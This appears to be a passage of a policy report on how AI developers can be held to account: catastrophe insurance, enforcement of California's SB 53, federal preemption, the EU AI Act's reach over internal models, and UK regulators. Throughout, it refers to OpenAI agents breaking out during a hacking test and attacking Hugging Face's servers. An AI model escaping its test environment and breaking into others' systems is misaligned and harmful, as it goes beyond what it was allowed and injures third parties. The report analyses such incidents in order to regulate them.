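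People who discover an injury later may also have missed notice of the bankruptcy. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company proposed telling users about the case through blog posts and links in the app. A user who never saw those notices might argue that the sale can't wipe out her claim. Some General Motors customers won that argument in 2016, when a federal appeals court held that they hadn't received proper notice before GM's bankruptcy sale.

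### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can cover harm that a company couldn't pay for itself. But it can also make the company careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. They can charge risky clients more, inspect them, make them pay part of each loss, refuse to insure the riskiest, and pay for safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the study.

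If the law made the $200 million subsidiary insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. The $20 million precaution would cut the premium by $50 million, so the subsidiary would now have a financial reason to buy it. But the insurer would have to know that the precaution halved the risk. Otherwise, it would charge the same premium either way, and the subsidiary would no longer have that reason.

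Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt strangers. Customers already punish a company whose product hurts them, so insurance adds less in those cases. He doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance without help. Insurers compete for clients by charging too little, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer.

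He therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the major developers would jointly own one specialized insurer. Each would then have a reason to insist that the others were careful, since it would help pay for their accidents. A developer couldn't satisfy the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would still be covering its losses with its own money.

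Ordinary insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses for general business policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. If such exclusions became common, a director sued over a model's escape might have no insurer to pay a settlement like Boeing's. Some specialist firms sell AI cover, but the amounts are small compared with the worst risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 3% of a $10 billion loss.

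An industry can insure against more damage than any one insurer will cover, as American nuclear operators do. Under a 1957 law, since amended, each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators must contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. If five AI developers each promised $2 billion, the $10 billion total could cover the accident in the example, but only 1% of the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example.

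## Can US states enforce their safety laws?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so most of the American duties described so far come from the states. The Constitution leaves states a general power to protect their residents but limits how they use it. A developer could challenge SB 53 by arguing that the act forces developers to speak, burdens trade with other states, or has been displaced by federal law. A judge who thought one of these arguments was likely to succeed could suspend the act within months, before deciding the case.

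### The enforcement record

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By early December there were no reports of a penalty case under the act, or of a lawsuit challenging it.

The first public accusation came in February. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the extra safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own framework required for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. A developer that writes its own rule can usually defend itself this way. In August, according to Mission Local, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying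 with SB 53".

California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older law when he sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as the right to clean water. California also used public nuisance law against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

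Older law gives Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found. That is a weak legal defense, but OpenAI could also argue that an attack on one company's servers didn't harm the wider public. In the complaint, Bonta tries to answer this argument by citing the dozens of other incidents that OpenAI has admitted.

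The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Suing gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other.

Private groups are also suing under the same statute. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a San Francisco court for injunctions, but not damages, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to fight the practice it is suing over.

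New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state can't have penalized anyone under it yet. Illinois's law is even newer, and no court appears to have ruled on either law.

### When a duty to publish is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts apply one of three tests when a state makes a company publish something.

1. Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive way to pursue it. Most laws fail. Courts generally use this test when a state makes somebody express an opinion.
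2. Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. This is the usual test for commercial speech, such as advertising.
3. Under a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The rule must be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Most such laws pass.

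A developer challenging SB 53 would probably start with *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general published the reports. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that this was the wrong test because the reports weren't advertising and made companies take positions on disputed political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California could have required less, for example by having companies disclose whether they moderated a category without defining it. The state settled in February 2025, giving up that part of the law but keeping the duty to post terms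 of service.

SB 53 makes a developer explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, but many people dispute that frontier models pose any such risk. A company that doesn't believe the risk is real could argue that California is forcing it to discuss the risk as if it were. California would answer that a model's score on a test of biological knowledge is a fact about a product, like the toxicity of a pesticide. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger reason for a law than informing the public about how a website defines hate speech.

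California's answer is stronger when the act requires a document that mostly reports facts. Keeping the document confidential also helps, though less than one might expect.

| | Mostly facts | Mostly judgments about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transparency report on a new model: fairly safe | Safety framework: most exposed |
| Sent to the state in confidence | Incident report: safest | Summary of risks from internal use: somewhat exposed |

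Governments require businesses to file tax returns and accident reports, and nobody seriously argues that these requirements violate the First Amendment. But in another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The companies had to give those assessments to the attorney general only on request, and the state had to keep them confidential. The court held that the First Amendment still applied, because the companies had to form an opinion and write it down.

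A legislature that wanted to protect its law from these rulings would ask developers for test results and incident logs, and have state experts judge the risk. SB 53 would lose much of its force under this approach, because that force comes from publicity.

### The training-data case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already brought a similar challenge to another California law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that the law compelled speech and also took its property without compensation, because a trade secret loses its value once competitors can read it.

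In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge* (2026) lists the case under a heading that calls the law "upheld". That overstates the ruling, because refusing to suspend a law isn't a final decision that it is constitutional.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj says he thinks companies could use the suit's arguments against other transparency laws. The property argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 summaries instead of suing. Developers that already publish safety frameworks have little to gain from challenging SB 53, and OpenAI's leaders have called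 for a stronger version. But one company that objects could still sue, and a ruling in its favor would set a precedent for the others.

### What the pork case left of the trade argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this the dormant commerce clause.

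The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but almost all of it comes from other states, so the farmers who had to rebuild their barns were mostly in states like Iowa. All nine justices rejected the pork producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

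The producers also argued that the law's costs outweighed its benefits, and lost five to four. However, six justices kept the test behind that argument. Under that test, a law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

SB 53 should survive that test because it treats developers from every state alike, many of the companies it covers are Californian, and writing a safety framework costs much less than rebuilding a barn. The existing state laws also don't conflict much. For example, a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident will usually meet California's too.

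The bill that Bonta and state senator Josh Becker have proposed would be harder to defend. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes its limits on AI development as "speed limits". The pork law applied to meat sold in California, but a cap on the computing power a company uses for self-improving AI would apply to the research itself, which might take place in a Texas data center. If the company's only link to California was its customers there, it could argue that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders, which the pork decision doesn't clearly allow. A court might confine the cap to work done in California, but then a developer could avoid it by moving the work out of the state.

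### Why an executive order can't displace state law

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. This can happen because Congress expressly overrides state rules, because a company can't obey both sets of rules, or because Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states can't add their own rules. In each case the power comes from Congress, directly or through an agency it has authorized. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it doesn't bind California or excuse a developer from complying with SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

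President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 therefore told officials to look for other ways to attack state AI laws. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order directed the Justice Department to set up a team whose main job is to challenge these laws. The attorney general created the team in January through the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in late April that it had missed that deadline.

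The Colorado case was the first in which the federal government directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). xAI had sued over a statute meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating, for example in hiring. The Justice Department argued that the statute itself required discrimination, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department didn't mention the task force in its announcement or interstate trade in its complaint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), Colorado had repealed the law by July, which probably left the court little to decide.

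In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case.

We can infer little about SB 53 from either case, because the law has nothing to do with discrimination or nude images. Moses expects the task force to resist any binding safety requirement that California adopts. So far, though, it has affected safety statutes only through the threat of a lawsuit, and that threat may still make legislators in other states more cautious.

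### Old federal statutes without deference

Attorney General Todd Blanche thinks the country doesn't need new AI laws, because officials can use existing ones (Charles (2026), *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November the Justice Department set up a second task force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Prosecutors can use existing law against fraud and deliberate hacking, but a federal agency that tried to regulate frontier models under an old statute would have a weaker legal case than it would have had a few years ago.

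From 1984 to 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, as long as the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's experience, especially if the agency has long held the same view, and they must respect a statute that clearly gives the agency discretion.

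Suppose the Commerce Department decided that letting a foreign customer use a model over the internet was an "export", and required safety tests before granting a license. Before 2024 the department could have defended this as a reasonable reading of an unclear word. Now it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading, even though it has long taken the opposite view of rented computing. Courts are also skeptical when officials find a major new power in an old law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs, although it does let him "regulate" imports. LawAI lists the same act among the powers that officials might use on AI.

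The loss of deference also makes it harder for agencies to displace state law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has opened an inquiry into preempting state AI rules, which California Attorney General Bonta opposes (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). The FCC would have to convince a judge that its main statute, a 1934 law on communication by wire and radio, covers the training of AI models. In 2019 an appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to stop every state from regulating broadband, because the commission had just given up most of its own power to regulate broadband.

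### One national rule or none

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law, and three proposals show what it might trade for preemption.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House budget provision, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Disclosure of catastrophic risks; audits twice a year |
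| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care; federal power to block unsafe models |

The Senate removed the first proposal by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar provision to that year's defense bill also failed. The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes its preemption clause, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft.

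The best argument for a national rule is that developers train a model once and people use it everywhere. If California slowed a model's development, customers in Ohio would wait too, even though they can't vote for California's legislators. A federal agency could also use classified intelligence and negotiate with other countries, which no state can do. The Justice Department's memo relies more on the claim that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" hurts start-ups. That claim is less convincing here because SB 53's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from most of the law's duties.

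Supporters of state laws answer that there may be no national rule to replace them. Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Two years later, one of them, Ro Khanna, still told Mission Local that the "better way to regulate it is at the federal level", but Congress had not regulated AI. If Congress had adopted the ten-year ban on state AI laws, no state could have enforced a safety statute when OpenAI's agents broke out.

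In November 2025, 36 attorneys general asked Congress not to block state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Ten months later, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to create a federal framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Congress could do both by setting minimum federal standards and letting states adopt stricter ones, as it has done for many pollution rules.

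A safety advocate might even accept full preemption in exchange for strong enough federal rules. Compulsory audits would go further than SB 53, and the Senate draft would create a power to block unsafe models, which no state has. The June draft is a worse deal, since its audits would be only as good as the agency supervising them, and states couldn't fill the gaps for three years.

Much would also depend on the ban's wording. A ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" would almost certainly suspend SB 53's framework duty. It might not affect Bonta's lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business, but OpenAI would argue that a court order about how it tests models regulates development too. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes attorneys general becoming quicker to sue AI developers under general consumer law. Such suits are also less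 vulnerable to the other constitutional challenges, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising and a ban on deception is not an unusual burden on trade.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The 2026 drafts will lapse unless the old Congress passes them in its last weeks. A ban on state laws with no federal safety rules attached now has little chance, since House Democrats wouldn't accept even the version that came with audits. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the news site Transformer, argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Preemption of state laws is the obvious thing for Democrats to offer in return.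 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already support a comprehensive federal bill.

The elections don't change who runs the Justice Department, so the department can keep challenging state laws until at least January 2029. California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times when he was the state's attorney general.

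## What the EU AI Act takes from product safety law

Congress and the American states are still contesting who should regulate frontier models, but European legislators gave that job to the European Commission when they passed the AI Act in 2024. For the Act, they adapted the method that the EU has used since the 1980s to regulate ordinary products such as toys and machines.

### How the EU makes a teddy bear safe

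Under EU law, a toy for children under three must not have parts small enough to swallow or inhale. Lawyers call this kind of rule an essential requirement. It states the required result and leaves companies to work out how to achieve it.

The European standards bodies, whose committees include engineers from companies and test laboratories, publish the details in a technical standard for toys called EN 71. A tester pulls on the bear's eye with a force of 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms. If the eye comes off and fits inside a cylinder about 32 millimeters wide, the bear fails. The company may prove that the bear is safe in some other way, but if it follows the standard, officials must presume that the bear meets the legal requirement unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

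The company then checks the bear, keeps the records, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. It can do the check itself if the standard covers every relevant risk. Otherwise it has to use an approved independent laboratory. Once the bear is on sale, national authorities can buy one, test it, and order the company to recall the rest.

This method answers part of Dickinson's objection that statutes about one technology become outdated, because engineers can revise a standard without a new law. But it assumes that somebody knows how to write the standard, that the danger begins when the company sells the product, and that officials can stop a foreign product from reaching customers. These conditions are harder to meet with a frontier model.

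### High-risk systems and late standards

The AI Act applies the method used for toys, with few changes, to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The seller must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, let a human oversee it, and make it appropriately accurate. Most sellers can check for themselves that their systems meet these requirements.

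It is hard to know what "appropriately" means. For example, it is unclear whether software passes if it wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. Toy testers have a test cylinder, but a company selling this software needs a standard that specifies what to measure and how. The Commission asked the standards bodies to finish the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The legal duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

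The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act as December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is now August 2028.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than those dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards bodies can still miss it. If they do, the Commission could write its own technical rules, ask for another delay, or let the duties begin with no agreed way to meet them.

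National governments were late too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had named their enforcement contact points by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

### A code in place of a standard

The delay didn't apply to frontier models, whose developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Legislators let these developers use the Code of Practice rather than waiting for standards. Independent experts drafted the code in under a year.

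| | Teddy bear | High-risk AI system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | No parts a small child could swallow | Appropriate accuracy, human oversight and so on | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" |
| Source of detail | EN 71 | Standards that missed their 2025 deadline | Code of Practice |
| Who checks it before sale | The company or an approved laboratory | Usually the company | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
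| Who polices the market | National authorities | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

The code has less legal force than a standard. A developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only a formal EU standard would give the developer the presumption that the toy company gets. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't follow the code has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission decides whether they are. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to justify its own methods to the Commission.

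The code is also much less specific. A developer that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, but the developer sets the criteria. This is like letting the toy company choose the width of the cylinder, as long as it explains its choice. The lack of decades of accident data on frontier models is a good reason for this approach. But it leaves the EU with much the same weakness as SB 53, except that the AI Office can challenge the developer's criteria as inadequate under the Act.

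### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Reported use by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| Evaluations | Test a model, if necessary with access to its source code, and hire outside experts to help | None |
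| Orders | Make a developer fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A 3% fine on a developer with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. Cal OES has no comparable power in California.

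The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

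OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about their models' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked because it judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Unlike METR and Redwood Research, the AI Office didn't have to accept OpenAI's limits on what it could examine, although its findings may stay confidential.

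Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further on September 11, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. But a recall would do little about the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had never released it. The AI Office would instead need to order safer testing, and its power to do that depends on whether the Act covers the test.

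### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each developer that received a request in August. Concentrating on five leading developers would give the unit about seven people for each, which might be enough to read their documents closely but not to repeat their tests. A developer may also release several models a year, each needing a new assessment.

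Outside experts could help with evaluations, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. But the July regulation expanded the office's enforcement role. If the office doesn't grow at the same pace, it will have to rely more on what developers tell it.

Its cases may also be slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. The Commission could therefore still issue a fine in 2036 for a breach that ended in September 2026. This would stop a developer from escaping a fine by delaying its answers, but a fine that late would do little to change how the company tests its next model.

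### When a model reaches the market

EU product rules mostly apply once a company places a product on the market, meaning that it first supplies the product for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business. A toy company can therefore test unsafe prototypes in its own workshop without a CE mark. This makes sense for toys, because children can't choke on a prototype that stays in the workshop. But a frontier model can attack another company's servers while its developer is still testing it.

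The AI Act nevertheless uses the same starting point. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's break-ins.

Read narrowly, the Act does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate article exempts testing before release. On this reading, a developer has no duty to evaluate a model, secure it or report its serious incidents until the developer supplies it to somebody in the EU, even if it is the developer's most dangerous model.

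*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out a broader reading. Suppose a developer gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased AI agent that writes code. The agent combines a model with software tools and permission to use the company's computers, and the Act calls this combination an AI system. A company puts a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under the Act's preamble, if a developer builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Act's duties for models would then apply even though no customer had used this one.

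Pistillo also argues that the narrow reading is odd because the Act could then cover a weak AI system that a developer uses internally but not a more dangerous one built on its most capable model.

The Commission takes a position between the two. Its guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Other internal uses are exempt. The agent in Dublin would probably count if it wrote essential code for the company's next chatbot, but not if it only organized the staff's calendars.

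| What the developer does with an unreleased model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Dublin use it to build products | Not covered | Covered |
| Only staff in San Francisco use it | Not covered | Possibly covered, if staff in the EU use what it produces |
| Researchers build it only to study how models deceive people | Not covered | Probably not covered, because of an exception for scientific research |
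| Engineers test whether it can hack, before anyone uses it for work | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The last row is the most important for safety, because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test of hacking ability. Pistillo makes a good case that the Act covers routine internal use, but accepts that testing before a model goes into service arguably falls outside the Act. The AI Office would have a better argument for applying the Act if OpenAI's staff were already using the same model for other work in the EU.

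Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission says begins with the first large training run. So once a developer sells a model in the EU, the AI Office can also ask how the developer tested it beforehand. Its questions might cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI has released that model. But Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

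This argument wouldn't cover the internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Commission's guidelines don't settle what a developer owes during development either. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the AI Office was expected to clarify this, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The guidelines don't bind courts anyway, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

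Legislators could remove the doubt by making the duties start when a developer that sells other models in the EU trains one above the computing threshold. This change would resemble LawAI's proposal for California. It would still not cover a laboratory that sold nothing in Europe, but the EU would find it hard to regulate such a laboratory under any rule.

### A representative in the EU

The AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. It does so because models arrive over the internet, often without an importer. With physical products such as toys, customs officers can stop an unsafe shipment at the border, and the importer is usually a European company that officials can penalize.

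The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years, and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Some firms, including Mätzler's, sell this service. Foreign developers of free and open-source models need a representative only if the model poses systemic risk.

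Officials can write to the representative, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, and the representative may be a small firm that holds none of the developer's money or secrets. A developer willing to ignore the Act can also choose not to appoint a representative. That is another breach, but the penalty is another fine that the Commission would have to collect from the developer.

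### Collecting a fine abroad

Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of any member state. If the developer has a subsidiary, a bank account or customers who owe it money in Europe, the Commission may be able to collect from those. If everything the developer owns is in California or China, the Commission would need help from a court there and would probably not get it. Privacy regulators had the same problem with Clearview AI.

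The Commission can pressure developers mainly by threatening their access to the European market, and this works better the more the market is worth to them. Suppose a foreign developer with no European assets has worldwide turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine is €60 million. If it earns €1 billion a year in the EU, paying the fine is much cheaper than leaving. If it earns €20 million a year there, the fine equals three years of European revenue, and the developer might leave or refuse to pay.

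If a company refused to pay a fine but kept selling its model, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model. The company might ignore that order too, so officials would need help from app stores, cloud companies or business customers. Berlin's privacy regulator tried this with DeepSeek's app, but it works less well for open weights that people have already downloaded.

### Evidence that the model rules work

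Answers to information requests are weak evidence that the AI Office can enforce the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic want to sell in Europe, so they have good reason to cooperate while little is required of them. An order that hurt a developer's business would be stronger evidence, such as an order to delay a profitable model until the developer had fixed its testing. The developer would probably challenge the order, and the AI Office would have to persuade EU judges that it had enough proof from 36 evaluators and a voluntary code.

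A dispute over a model that escaped during testing would matter more than one over a chatbot already on sale, because it could decide whether the Act covers such tests. If the Court of Justice held that it doesn't, the AI Office could still regulate the models that Europeans buy, but it would need new legislation to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The deadline for older models will provide evidence of how foreign developers respond to the Act. Developers that placed models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring them into compliance. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is one such model. If the AI Office concludes that R1 poses systemic risk, DeepSeek will need a representative in the EU, even though anyone can download the model for free.

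## How the UK, China, Japan and South Korea build on existing regulators

The EU passed a law that sets duties for frontier models and gives the AI Office power to recall those models. Britain has no such law and relies mostly on regulators that Parliament created for other purposes. China has extended its internet controls to chatbots instead of passing a general AI law. Japan and South Korea have each passed an AI act, but both leave most of the work to existing ministries.

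Suppose officials in one of these countries learn that a chatbot already on sale will help anyone break into an electricity company's control systems. A practical test of that country's law is whether somebody could make the chatbot's provider withdraw it the next day, and under what legal power.

### British regulators and the model underneath

A 2022 British policy paper proposed regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. The Financial Conduct Authority therefore oversees a bank's use of a model to approve loans, and the medicines regulator oversees software that reads X-rays. The policy paper also told regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance to new rules.

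This leaves nobody responsible for the underlying model. If a model that approves loans could also help a terrorist grow a pathogen, the Financial Conduct Authority would have no reason to act. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) found that many regulators lacked money, powers and technical expertise. At the time, the government had set aside £10 million to build regulators' AI skills and £400 million for its new AI Safety Institute, which had no regulatory powers.

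Existing regulators can stop an AI product that breaks their rules. In October 2023 the UK's privacy regulator threatened to make Snap withdraw My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, because Snap had apparently not assessed the privacy risks to children properly. Snap redid the assessment, and the regulator closed the case the following May. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act 2023 and ask a court to block a website. But when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people in early 2026, Ofcom could investigate the social network X but not the separate Grok service, because the act didn't cover every chatbot. The government promised to close that gap. Even then, Ofcom would be enforcing rules about illegal and harmful content, which don't suit a model that is dangerous because it's good at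 hacking.

On Tuesday, ministers would probably have to turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens national security. They could try to use it to make internet companies block the chatbot or data centers shut it down. The regulations would lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament didn't approve them. Ministers would also have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might not be enough. They didn't use these powers even for COVID-19, so a court would have almost no precedent for using them on software. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September 2026 for emergency powers designed for the purpose, including an AI "kill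 switch".

### An institute that has to ask

Britain's best source of warning would be the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its more than 100 technical specialists test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and look for signs that a model could escape human control. AISI recently found that two OpenAI models could pass its hardest hacking test. It can publish such a result or warn ministers and the developer, but it can't delay a release or require a developer to share a model.

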